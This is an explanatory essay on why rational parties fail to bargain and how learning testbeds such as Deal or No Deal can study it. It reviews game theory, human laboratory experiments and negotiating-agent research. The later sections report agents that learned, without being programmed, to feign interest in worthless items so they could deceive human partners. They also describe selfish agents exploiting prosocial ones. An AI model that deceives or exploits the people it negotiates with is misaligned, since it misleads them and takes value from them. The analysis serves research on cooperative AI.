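# Learning testbeds for private information, commitment and bargaining breakdown

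## Why rational parties fail to agree, and what a testbed must contain

Bargaining is the process by which parties who could all gain from an agreement decide which one to make. A buyer and a seller haggle over a price, two firms over a licence, two states over a border. They often succeed, but sometimes they end in a strike, a lawsuit or a war that leaves every party worse off than a deal available at the start would have. Such an outcome is a bargaining failure, and its deadweight loss is the value that the parties could have shared but nobody received.

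Economists and political scientists have studied such failures since the 1950s. Computer scientists came to the subject later, with different methods. Much of their work on groups of agents uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that produced more reward. Two learners that have to divide something between them face a small bargaining problem, and researchers can use their game as a testbed by watching agreements form or collapse, changing one rule, and running it again. What researchers can learn from a collapse depends on whether the game contains the conditions that make rational parties fail to agree, and they need theory to identify those conditions.

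### The puzzle of costly fighting

The usual starting point is war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when fighting is costly for both. He argued that both sides would have preferred to reach the same settlement without the war, so an explanation has to identify what kept them from finding a deal beforehand. Many scholars had explained war by saying that leaders sometimes expect to gain more from it than they lose, which Fearon thought left this question unanswered.

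He made the point with a simple model. Two states, A and B, dispute a territory, and A's share of it can be anything from 0 to 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p* and otherwise B does, and the fight costs them *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fighting is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. A therefore prefers any share above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to a fight, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The divisions between those two points, which both states prefer to war, form the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so the range is wider when war is more destructive.

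In Fearon's illustration, two sides bargain over $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth $30 to each. This is the disagreement outcome, what each side gets if they reach no deal. Both sides do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

The result rests on three assumptions: there is some true probability of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently; neither side likes to gamble over the stakes; and the stakes can be divided finely. Fearon thought none of them very restrictive. He acknowledged that leaders can be irrational, or can enjoy the spoils of a war while others suffer for it, but he set those cases aside to ask what could still go wrong when neither was true.

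### A hidden fact and a reason to lie about it

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 100, and each would win a fight half the time. Fighting costs A 10. It costs B either 5 or 35. B knows which, but A knows only that the two are equally likely. A names the share it wants, and B accepts or fights.

A fight is worth 40 to A, 45 to a B with the low cost (a tough B), and 15 to a B with the high cost (a weak B). A tough B will therefore concede up to 55 and a weak B up to 85. If A demands 55, both kinds accept and A gets 55. If A demands 85, the weak B accepts and the tough B fights, so A gets 85 half the time and 40 the other half, an average of 62.5. A demand between 55 and 85 leads to just as many fights, and A gets less when B accepts. A therefore demands 85, and half of all encounters end in a fight.

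After each of those fights A has 40 and B has 45, although an even split would have given each 50. A still made no mistake, because the risky demand is its better choice whenever it puts the chance of facing a weak B above one in three. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes this choice as a trade-off between risk and return, in which a more generous offer is more likely to avert war but leaves less for the side that makes it.

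B cannot reduce the risk of war simply by telling A its cost. If A took B's word and demanded only 55 from anyone who claimed to be tough, a weak B would make the claim too, since it would then keep 45 instead of 15. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proved a general version of this result. If making an announcement does not itself lower B's payoff, then in any equilibrium where A does not pick its demand at random, A demands the same whatever B says, and the risk of war does not change. The fight results from private information together with an incentive to misstate it. Private information alone would not cause it, because both sides would gain if B could credibly reveal its cost.

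His historical cases show the two forms this takes. In July 1914 the hidden fact was Russia's willingness to fight. The Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He was sincere, but the German secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". In 1904 the hidden fact was Japan's strength. Russian leaders felt almost sure of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate just by saying it was strong, and explaining its plans as proof would have spoiled them.

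Actions can convey information when words cannot, provided that a weaker party would not gain by copying them. In the example, a weak B gains 30 by passing for tough, so sending the signal must reduce its payoff by more than 30. Fearon observes that the actions that best meet this condition, such as mobilising troops, do so because they create a real risk of war. The same difficulty arises in ordinary commerce, where a buyer and a seller who hide the prices they would accept cannot in general be sure of completing every worthwhile sale, whatever the rules of trade.

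### A promise that nobody will keep

Powell doubted that private information was enough to explain war. Drawing on Fearon's later study of civil wars, he noted that some last for decades, even though both sides usually know each other's strength and resolve well after a few years of fighting. The run-up to the Second World War fits the explanation even worse. In the standard model, a fully informed state always prefers accommodating its adversary to fighting it. But as Britain became surer of what Hitler wanted, after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, it became less willing to accommodate him. Powell therefore looked for causes of war that operate even when both sides have complete information.

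In a two-period example, parties A and B have 100 to share in each period. A would win a fight with probability 0.9 in the first period, but only 0.2 in the second. A fight reduces each side's payoff by 10, and a fight in the first period settles both periods. Both sides know all of this.

Fighting now gives A 0.9 × 200 − 10, or 170, and gives B 10, so A will choose peace only if it is worth more than 170. B can hand over all of the first 100. In the second period, however, B could get 0.8 × 100 − 10, or 70, by fighting, so it will never leave A more than 30. The best peace that B will honour is therefore worth 130 to A, and A attacks. Both would do better under a binding deal that gave A all of the first 100 and 80 of the second. A would get 180 and B 20, ten more each than from war. They face a commitment problem because B would gladly sign this deal now but would have every reason to break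 it a period later, and A knows that.

Fearon used a model of this type to explain preventive war. The declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown strong, even though it may not fear being attacked later.

Powell found a condition that covers this case and several others. Bargaining breaks down when the rising party's fallback, meaning what it can secure by fighting, grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is the total to be divided minus both parties' present fallbacks. In the example, B's fallback rises from 10 to 70, an increase of 60, while the surplus is 200 − 170 − 10, or 20. If A's chance of winning had fallen only to 0.6, the increase would have been exactly 20 and A would have had no reason to prefer war. A's decline therefore causes war only if it is fast relative to the cost of fighting.

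The condition applies to first-strike advantages as well, because a side that bargains instead of striking gives the other side the chance to strike. It also applies to disputes over things that are themselves a source of strength, such as the Golan Heights, where a concession weakens a party's position in the next round of bargaining.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, objected that this account is incomplete because it does not specify how fighting cures the inability to commit. The example illustrates their point, since it leads to war only because it stipulates that a fight now settles both periods. If the fight settled only the first, it would be worth 80 to A, less than the 100 that B would hand over in peace, and there would be no war.

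Fearon's remaining cause was a stake that nobody can divide, such as a throne. If only a few outcomes are possible, none of them may lie in the bargaining range. He gave this less weight than the other two causes, because parties can usually add money, link the dispute to other issues or take turns. Powell argued that it is actually a commitment problem. Two sides can always avoid the losses of war by drawing lots with the same odds as the war. In the first example, a coin toss would be worth 50 to each, while fighting would be worth 40 to A and 45 to a tough B. But whoever loses the toss can still fight. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, described a version of the lottery that AI systems might use, in which the two sides use a war simulator they both trust to decide who gets the territory.

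### Binding demands that clash

Writers on conflict between AI systems add a cause that Fearon's article lacks. Clifton's essay *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities) lists miscoordination alongside private information and the inability to commit. Its central example is incompatible commitments, which are binding demands that the parties make separately and that cannot all be met. If A and B each irrevocably commit to take at least 60 out of 100 before learning what the other has done, they will fight even if neither has secrets about its strength or costs and both can commit perfectly. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with such conflicts, also lists incompatible commitments as a separate cause and compares them to the crash in a game of Chicken.

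Researchers disagree about whether coordination failure is a separate cause. Their disagreement involves the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party can do better by changing only its own. Powell mentions in a footnote that Fearon had suggested coordination failure to him as a further approach. Powell thought it a weak one, because a game with both a peaceful and a violent equilibrium doesn't explain why the parties end up in the violent one. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, treats coordination failure as a commitment problem. Clifton answers that rational parties need not be in an equilibrium at all, because each can respond sensibly to its own guess about the other and that guess can be wrong.

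Clifton's view seems more plausible for agents from different developers, since nothing guarantees that their guesses agree. Separating the causes also matters in practice, because the ability to bind oneself solves a commitment problem but also makes clashing demands possible. Clifton warns that a greater ability to commit could make conflict from such demands more likely.

### The difference from a social dilemma

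Machine-learning research on cooperation has focused far more on social dilemmas, games in which each party gains by defecting even though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version in Clifton's research agenda, two players each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. A shared fishery has the same structure with more players, since each boat gains by catching more fish but together the boats deplete the stock.

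Nobody in these games is in doubt about what cooperation would be. The prisoners should keep quiet and the boats should catch less, and the whole trouble is the temptation to do otherwise. In the private-information example the trouble lies elsewhere. Had A and a tough B agreed on an even split, neither would have wished to break the agreement. They never got that far, because A could not tell which B it was facing. (Real fisheries have this problem as well, as soon as the boats must agree how to divide a quota.)

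The commitment example is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Clifton's essay calls the classic example of the inability to commit, because B's later wish to keep 70 is a temptation to defect. It differs in that the terms of the deal are themselves in dispute and the fight is final. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players can sustain cooperation by answering a defection in one round with a defection in the next. Fearon imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, they cannot sustain cooperation this way, because the victim cannot retaliate. A learning method that produces cooperation through reciprocity has therefore not been shown to solve the problem that A and B face.

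### Five things to look for

The theory suggests judging a bargaining testbed by five elements: a disagreement outcome that leaves the parties worse off, a hidden fact worth lying about, the ability or inability to make binding commitments, several efficient deals that the parties rank differently, and parties trained separately. A testbed with only two or three of these can still be useful, as long as nobody treats its results as evidence about the others.

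The disagreement outcome may be nothing, a delay or a costly fight, and its severity changes how the parties bargain. If A's cost of fighting in the first example rises from 10 to 30, the risky demand is worth only 52.5 on average, so A asks for 55 and the fights disappear. Results from a single cost level can therefore mislead, so a good testbed lets the experimenter vary the cost.

To test bargaining under private information, a testbed needs hidden facts that their owners gain by misstating. If two agents value different items and would both profit from saying so, they only have to communicate, which is much easier. An environment that automatically carries out every accepted offer rules out the commitment problem. Even if agents can break their agreements, the problem may hardly arise when their relative strength never shifts and striking first brings no advantage. Leventoğlu and Slantchev's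 objection shows that the designer also has to decide what a fight settles permanently.

With both elements, an experimenter can diagnose why agents fight, which history does not allow. If agents stop fighting once the experimenter reveals the hidden fact, the cause was private information; if they stop once they can sign an enforceable contract, the cause was a commitment problem. The political scientist Kai Quek has studied rationalist causes of war in laboratory experiments with human players. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tests language models by changing one condition at a time: the number of rivals, their knowledge of when the game will end, or their ability to send messages.

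*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example of a game with several efficient deals. Two people want to go to a concert together, and each must choose Bach or Stravinsky without knowing the other's choice. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, they get nothing. Both outcomes in which they choose the same concert are Nash equilibria. Both are also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could help one person without hurting the other.

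Which concert is the cooperative choice depends on the welfare function, the rule that scores an outcome for both people together. Bach has the higher sum of payoffs, 5 to 4, but Stravinsky gives the worse-off person more, 2 to 1. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over disagreement. Here, that means choosing the concert by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, against 4 for either concert. Each of these rules is defensible, and two agents that follow different ones may well end up with nothing. The rules conflict here because the payoffs are lopsided. If the concerts paid 3 and 2 one way round and 2 and 3 the other, the coin toss would be acceptable under every impartial rule, and the agents would have no reason to disagree about which rule to use.

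Separate training matters because learning agents trained together can develop a shared habit, such as always choosing Bach. In self-play, where a researcher trains or tests an agent against itself or against partners trained with it, these agents will score perfectly without being able to settle a disagreement, since they have never had one. In cross-play, the researcher tests an agent against partners from separate training runs, so it can't rely on that shared habit. Cross-play is also closer to the situation Stastny and colleagues have in mind, in which two companies each train a system to negotiate for them and the systems first meet after release.

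## Human laboratory experiments on the causes of war

Quek (2013) points out in *Rationalist Causes of War* that private information is hard to study from the historical record, because every international crisis involves some of it and nobody can establish afterwards everything each side was hiding. In a laboratory, an experimenter can decide who knows what and which promises are binding, and can pay participants according to how well they do. Political scientists and economists have run a handful of such experiments, and their designs are a good model for a testbed meant to separate the causes of conflict.

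### Switching one cause on at a time

In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) set out to isolate the effects of private information and of the commitment problem. Players in a crisis bargaining game can settle through an offer or go to war. Quek creates the commitment problem by removing enforcement, which lets a player later go back on an offer. A separate comparison varies whether the players face private information.

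The commitment problem made conflict much more common. Private information made no significant difference while power was shifting. Quek also examined Japan's decision-making just before the Pacific War, to check that the laboratory effect resembled something real governments had faced.

The comparison involved a power shift, and a large enough shift can cause war whatever the players know, so the result does not show that private information is harmless. In the earlier two-period example, A's chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Suppose that B's cost of fighting is either 5 or 35 and only B knows which. Even a B with the higher cost would concede no more than 55 in the second period, so peace is worth at most 155 to A, while attacking at once is worth 170. A therefore attacks whether or not it knows B's cost. But when the two sides' strength was constant, the same hidden cost led to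 a fight half the time. To measure the effect of private information alone, an experiment needs a treatment in which power stays constant.

In his thesis, Quek also tested remedies for each problem. Enforcement reduced conflict whether it came from outside the game, arose within it, or came about inadvertently. Signals had mixed results. When players could pay to send a threat, senders behaved as the theory predicts but receivers did not. A researcher who recorded only the number of wars would miss this, since a signal can fail either because strong players do not send it or because receivers do not believe it.

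*To Commit or not to Commit?* (2014) reports a laboratory test of a model by Konrad and Thum, in which two parties negotiate over a shared project and each party's cost of contributing is private. In the model, agreement becomes less likely if one party can commit itself in advance. This commitment is unilateral, whereas Quek's enforcement holds a player to an offer made to the other side, so a testbed needs separate switches for the two.

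### A longer future can mean more fighting

People playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tend to cooperate more when they are more likely to meet again. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested a model by Fearon that predicts the reverse when bargaining strength is about to change.

Players A and B divide a resource worth 1 in each period. A proposes a division, and B accepts or rejects it. If B rejects it, each player pays 0.2 and the computer draws a winner, who receives the whole resource in that period and all later ones. Both players know that A's chance of winning is 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 from the second onwards. After each period, the game continues with probability 0.3 in one treatment and 0.7 in the other.

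B is the declining side. At the higher probability, the game lasts 3.33 periods on average, so fighting at once is worth 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2, or 2.13, to B. If B keeps the peace, A will leave B only 0.24 in each later period, which adds up to 0.56 on average. Even if A gives B the whole resource in the first period, peace is worth 1.56 to B, so B should reject every offer. At the lower probability, fighting is worth 0.80 to B and the later periods are worth only 0.07, so B should accept any first offer of 0.73 or more.

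In general, no first offer can prevent war when

δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)²

where δ is the probability of another period, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, and *c*<sub>B</sub> is B's cost of fighting. With these numbers the two sides of the inequality are equal at δ = 0.5.

Thirty-six students took part in each treatment. Each student played eleven anonymous opponents in turn, then played all eleven again. Tingley found almost no difference in the first round of meetings, when B players rejected 54% of first offers in the longer game and 55% in the shorter one. In the second round, they rejected 63% in the longer game and 51% in the shorter one, a gap that could still be due to chance (*p* = 0.08, one-sided test). The evidence is stronger for generous first offers of at least 0.7. In the second round,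 B players rejected 61% of these in the longer game and 35% in the shorter one.

The theory predicts rejection rates of 100% and zero, so the difference was in the right direction but much smaller than predicted. In the shorter game, A's low offers seem to explain much of the discrepancy. The average first offer rose from 0.56 to 0.63 as players gained experience, but it stayed below the 0.73 that B should have held out for. If B expected A to exploit its later strength, accepting 0.63 would give B about 0.70 in total, less than the 0.80 from fighting. Many of the rejections may therefore have been sensible.

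Power shifts in both of Tingley's treatments, so the experiment varies the severity of the commitment problem but never removes it. It therefore complements Quek's design and *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*, in which Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned people to the conditions that create the problem.

### Fighting to escape the cost of arms

A commitment problem can cause a fight even when neither side is in decline. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, studied two equal sides who cannot make a binding agreement to disarm. They compete for a prize of 100 in every round, and each pays 30 for arms. If both choose "split", each gets half of the prize and keeps 20 after paying for arms. If either chooses "flip", they fight, which destroys 30 of that round's prize, and the computer picks the winner at random.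 The winner keeps 40 in that round after paying for arms, then receives 100 in each later round without buying arms. The loser loses the 30 it spent on arms and gets nothing in later rounds.

Each pair chooses only once, at the start, knowing how likely each round is to be followed by another. A player who cares only about average earnings should split if that probability is below one third and flip if it is above. Seventy-two UCLA students made these choices against a series of different opponents.

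| Probability of another round | Average points for each player if both split | Average points for each player if either flips | Choices to flip | Pairs that ended in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 92% |

The statistical tests treat the 384 choices at each probability as independent, but only 72 people made them, so the results look more certain than they are. Still, the jump from the first row to the second is large, and it appeared in every session, including one that began with the highest probability and worked down. In the first row, players chose to flip only about a quarter of the time, yet nearly half of the pairs ended in conflict because either player could start it.

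McBride and Skaperdas took their three continuation probabilities from Pedro Dal Bó's experiment on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a higher chance of another round led to more cooperation. In their own game, it led to more war. Making agents more patient could therefore reduce defection in a social dilemma but increase fighting in a bargaining problem.

Counting every fight as a bargaining failure would be misleading, because the count would be highest where splitting was the worse choice. In the lower two rows, fighting gives both sides a higher average payoff than the split they are offered. It is wasteful only compared with disarmament, which would be worth 100 to each player in the second row and 200 in the third, but which the game does not let them choose. A fight leaves both sides worse off on average than the available deal only when there is no future.

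The result also depends on how destructive war is. McBride and Skaperdas fixed the destruction at 30 whatever the sides spent on arms. In *The Costs of Conflict* (2014), Smith and colleagues argue that destruction should depend on the level of arms, an assumption that makes cooperation more likely, and describe an experiment that compares the two assumptions.

### What carries over to learning agents

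Learning testbeds can most easily borrow the factorial design, in which the experimenter runs every combination of the conditions. This is expensive with people. Tingley, for example, kept the parameters fixed within each session and had to recruit a new group for each treatment. With learning agents, a researcher can start from identical copies and train them with constant or shifting power, known or hidden costs, and with or without enforceable contracts. This gives eight combinations, including those needed to test whether private information matters only when power is stable.

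A theoretical prediction for each cell is just as useful, because it helps a researcher find the cause of a fight. Learners in Tingley's shorter game might fight because A offers less than 0.73 or because B rejects offers above 0.73, and these are different faults. The prediction also shows that a seemingly technical setting can decide the outcome. Reinforcement learners usually have a discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Tingley notes that a random stopping rule is formally equivalent to a discount factor shared by the players. Programmers often set this number at about 0.99. In Tingley's game, war is the predicted result for any value above 0.5, so agents with the usual setting would be expected to fight even if the game had no stopping rule.

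The human conflict rates are much less useful as a standard for learners, because people in these experiments cared about more than their own average earnings. Tingley's subjects rarely offered less than half, and when they did, the other side almost always refused, just as people tend to refuse unfair offers in simpler games. McBride and Skaperdas found that five of their 72 subjects never chose to fight, even when fighting paid almost twice as much on average. They suggest that a dislike of risk or of unequal outcomes may explain such choices, although some people may have misunderstood the game. A reinforcement learner has none of these motives unless its designer includes them in the reward.

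Human restraint matters most when demands are binding. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlass and Miettinen (2025) let people commit themselves before bargaining began. In one version, only the responder, who receives the offer, could commit, which gave her the same power as someone making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Responders used this power less aggressively than the theory predicts and demanded less than people who made such offers. Agents that maximise only their own reward may not hold back in this way. If they don't, two agents that can commit at the same moment would be more likely than two people to make incompatible demands, and human experiments would understate this danger.

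The stakes were also small. Tingley's subjects earned an average of $17 or $24, depending on the treatment, for about an hour. In two of McBride and Skaperdas's three sessions, the loser of a fight paid 30 points, or 75 cents, and every subject began with enough points to rule out bankruptcy. Behavior at these stakes is weak evidence of how leaders behave when a war could destroy them. For a learner, the relevant quantity is the cost of fighting relative to the prize, not the absolute size of the reward.

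The way both experiments matched players is also worth copying. People played against a series of strangers, which is closer to cross-play than to self-play.

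## Deal or No Deal: splitting items whose values are hidden

In Deal or No Deal, two players divide a few books, hats and balls, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Facebook's AI laboratory, introduced the game by adapting an earlier bargaining task. Researchers still train negotiating agents on it.

The pool holds five to seven items. Each player privately learns how many points one book, one hat and one ball are worth to it, and the whole pool is always worth 10 points to each player. Every type of item has some value to at least one player, and at least one type has value to both, so they cannot both score 10. The players then chat in ordinary English. When one declares a deal, each separately enters the division it thinks they agreed on. If the entries match, each player scores the value of its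 share. Both score nothing if the entries conflict or if the players give up, which they may do after ten turns.

Under these rules some division always gives both players at least one point, so every missed deal is a bargaining failure.

### One split, with and without a lie

Suppose the players have the following pool and values.

| | Book | Hat | Ball | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the pool | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 items |
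| Value of each to A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 points |
| Value of each to B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 points |

The players earn the most points in total when each item goes to whoever values it more. A takes both hats for 6 points, and B takes the books and the ball for 8, for a total of 14. If A honestly says that it mainly wants the hats, the two can easily find this division.

A can do better by pretending to want the books. Suppose it claims that a book is worth 2, a hat 1 and a ball 2, so that the full set still adds up to 10. It asks for the books, lets B object, and then gives them up in return for both hats and the ball. B scores 6 and believes A has settled for 4, but A scores 7.

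When A lies, A gains one point and B loses two, a deadweight loss of one point. This loss would not show up in two common measures, because the players still reached a deal and the deal is Pareto-optimal. Someone who judged fairness by how close the scores are would even prefer 7 and 6 to 6 and 8. An experimenter would notice the loss only by recording something like the sum of the scores, which falls from 14 to 13, or their product, which falls from 48 to 42.

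Lying is also risky. An accommodating B might give A the books and keep the hats and the ball. A would then score 3 and B would score 4, which is worse for both than the honest deal. This also counts as a bargaining failure under the definition used here, even though the players agreed.

### Imitating people, then playing for points

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers agreed on a division in 80.1% of dialogues and scored 6.0 on average. Of their deals, 76.9% were Pareto-optimal. Workers earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score, so failing to agree cost them very little.

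The researchers trained a neural network to predict, word by word, what people wrote in these dialogues, given the pool and one player's values. The network also learned to predict the division the players entered at the end. An agent that writes its messages this way imitates human negotiators rather than maximizing its score, and it compromised too readily.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a copy of the imitation agent against the original in 4,086 simulated conversations. The copy's reward depended on how far its score was above or below its running average. They kept the original fixed because when both networks learned, their language drifted away from English. To protect the copy's English, they also gave it one round of imitation training after every four reinforcement-learning updates.

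The last addition was planning during the conversation. Before each turn, the agent drafts ten messages and simulates five complete continuations of each, using its own network to write both sides. It sends the message with the best average result, giving less weight to endings in which the players would probably enter different divisions.

| Agent | Points against the imitation agent (agent, partner) | Deals with the imitation agent | Points against people (agent, person) | Deals with people | Pareto-optimal share of deals with people |
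|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4, 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7, 5.8 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1, 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3, 5.0 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| With planning | 7.3, 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2, 5.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| With both | 8.3, 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6, 4.2 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

Both additions raised the agent's score against the imitation agent, but with people, the agent that had both scored slightly less than the plain imitation agent did. It averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal, but it reached one in only 57.2% of games, so its average over all games was 4.6. It outscored its human partners only because they lost even more from its toughness than it did. The two sides together averaged 8.8 points, compared with 10.5 when people played the imitation agent. The share of deals that were Pareto-optimal still rose, because that measure leaves out games without a deal.

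Lewis and colleagues traced the failures to the agents' aggressive tactics. The agents tended to repeat the same demand in new words, which worked on the frozen imitator, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

They also found many cases in which an agent feigned interest in an item that was worthless to it and later gave the item up as a concession. In one dialogue, the agent valued only the two hats, at 5 points each. It began by asking for everything except the ball, then offered to take just the hats. The person accepted, which gave the agent 10 points and the person 6. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and the people in the training dialogues had generally been honest.

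Lewis and colleagues concluded that their agents had learned to deceive. They give examples as evidence but do not report how often the tactic appeared or how much it earned. An agent that opens with a large demand and then retreats would produce the same dialogue without modelling its partner's beliefs. In this case the tactic wasted no points, since 16 is the highest combined score those values allow. It may have helped the agent by keeping the person from asking for a hat.

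### Selfish agents and cheap talk

These agents learned their English from people. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) asked in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* whether agents that start without any language would learn to exchange information about their values. They trained pairs of agents together from scratch on a similar game with peppers, cherries and strawberries.

The agents took turns. On each turn, an agent could send a proposed division, which took effect if the partner accepted it, and a string of up to six symbols with no fixed meaning. The symbols are cheap talk, which the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) defines as messages that are free to send, non-binding and unverifiable. Cao and colleagues turned each channel on or off independently. When only the symbol channel was on, the agents still made proposals, but the partner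 could not see them and had to decide whether to accept from the symbols alone.

Each agent was rewarded for its own points in selfish pairs and for the sum of both agents' points in prosocial pairs. The results below are fractions of the highest total the two agents could have reached, averaged over 20 training runs.

| Reward | No communication | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
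| Own points | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Sum of both agents' points | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents gained nothing from the symbols. They mostly sent one symbol over and over, and they asked for everything on each turn. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the agents' values from the messages. For selfish pairs, it correctly guessed 21% of the first agent's values and 25% of the second's, compared with 20% by chance. For prosocial pairs, it correctly guessed 26% of the first agent's values and 81% of the second's. The second agent had learned to announce its values, and the first had learned to use them to work out the best division.

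Cao and colleagues read this as support for the view that language needs cooperation to emerge. The result fits the game theory of cheap talk, and the 2020 survey mentions a similar failure among self-interested agents in social dilemmas. But the theory, which goes back to Crawford and Sobel (1982), allows some honest information to pass when interests partly coincide, as they do here. In the worked split, both players gain if B learns that A prefers hats to books. Hidden proposals made honest talk unusually hard, because an agent could describe one division and submit another without its partner seeing the difference. The agents also had no memory of earlier games, so they could not punish a liar. Cao and colleagues suspected that repeated play would give the symbols more meaning.

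In the original game, players score only if their final entries match, so even a player that lies about its values has a reason to be truthful about the division it is agreeing to.

The prosocial result has less to do with bargaining. Two agents that both receive the sum have the same goal, so neither has any reason to mislead the other. A selfish agent can also exploit an agent rewarded this way. In one experiment, a selfish agent trained with a community of nine selfish agents and one prosocial agent. In games with the prosocial agent, using visible proposals, it collected 81% of its maximum possible score. When name tags let it identify the other agents, it collected 96%.

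### Better partners to learn from

In *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) trained agents to negotiate with simple moves (propose, insist, agree, disagree, end) instead of sentences. Agents trained by imitation were passive, while agents trained by reinforcement learning kept repeating the same unfair proposal to their partner. Kwon and colleagues attributed this aggression to the partner, which did not change during training. It had learned from a fixed set of dialogues in which nobody behaved like that, so it could not respond well to agents that learned to push it.

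The remedy was to keep improving the partner. When the learner made a move that was very unlikely under the partner's model, an expert program trained on the full set of human dialogues took over the rest of the negotiation. The other agents had started with a deliberately poor selection of those dialogues. The partner then trained on the expert's moves, which made it better able to refuse bullying demands in later games.

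In simulated games and in a test with 101 people, the resulting agent gained a larger advantage over its partners than one trained by alternating imitation and reinforcement learning, and it reached more Pareto-optimal deals than pure reinforcement learning. But the improvement in joint outcomes was small. The two players reached the highest possible joint score in 4% of its simulated negotiations, compared with 3% for pure reinforcement learning and 7% for plain imitation. All the agents scored less than the people they played against. When Kwon and colleagues added a reward for Pareto-optimal deals, the players reached more agreements, but a smaller share of them were Pareto-optimal, perhaps because an all-or-nothing reward gives a learner little guidance.

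Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single partner with a growing population and used no human data. Each new agent learned the best reply it could find to a mixture of the earlier ones. During a game, the agent used a neural network to guess its partner's hidden values from the offers so far, then searched ahead through possible offers and replies, much as a chess program does. Two of the final agents, chosen as the most cooperative and the fairest, applied the idea behind the Nash bargaining solution by judging each imagined ending by the product of the two players' points instead of the agent's own points alone.

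Five agents negotiated with 129 people, who made formal offers instead of chatting and earned money for every point. A standard reinforcement learner trained in self-play scored highest among the agents, averaging 6.50 points while its human partners averaged 5.86. The fairest agent averaged 5.98 and its partners 7.39. Their combined average of 6.69 per player was close to the 6.93 that people achieved with each other.

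The extra value therefore went to the human side. The two agents' own scores differ by an amount within the margin of error, but the difference suggests that a developer who cared only about its own side would have little reason to deploy the fair agent.

In this study, people reached a deal in 482 of 483 games with each other and 526 of 547 games with agents. In the 2017 dialogues, about one pair in five failed to agree. Li and colleagues changed both the payment and the form of communication, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. But it suggests that many of the earlier failures came from carelessness, misunderstanding or low-stakes displays of annoyance, and that hidden values alone rarely stop people from reaching a deal.

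### Language models play the game

Large language models write fluent English, but they were not at first competent at the game. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement in only 6.8% of games against itself. It invented items, got its own item values wrong and submitted divisions that contradicted what it had just agreed to.

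The model played 500 games against itself and was then trained further on the dialogues with above-average scores. This process was repeated up to ten times. Agreement rose to 96.4% in self-play and from 13.3% to 76.5% with people. The average score with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9, but nearly all of this gain came from completing more games. The model had learned to follow the rules, but there was little sign that it had learned to bargain. Among games with people that ended in a deal, later versions scored no better than earlier ones, and only 49% of the final model's games with people were Pareto-optimal.

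Liao and colleagues also found that inconsistent messages fell from 27% to 6% during training, and contrasted this with the growth of deception that Lewis and colleagues had described. The findings conflict less than this contrast suggests. The 27% includes false statements about values, impossible proposals and contradictions of earlier agreements, many of which were plain mistakes. An agent can feign interest in books it doesn't want and later concede them without sending any such message, so a fall in inconsistent messages doesn't rule out this kind of deception.

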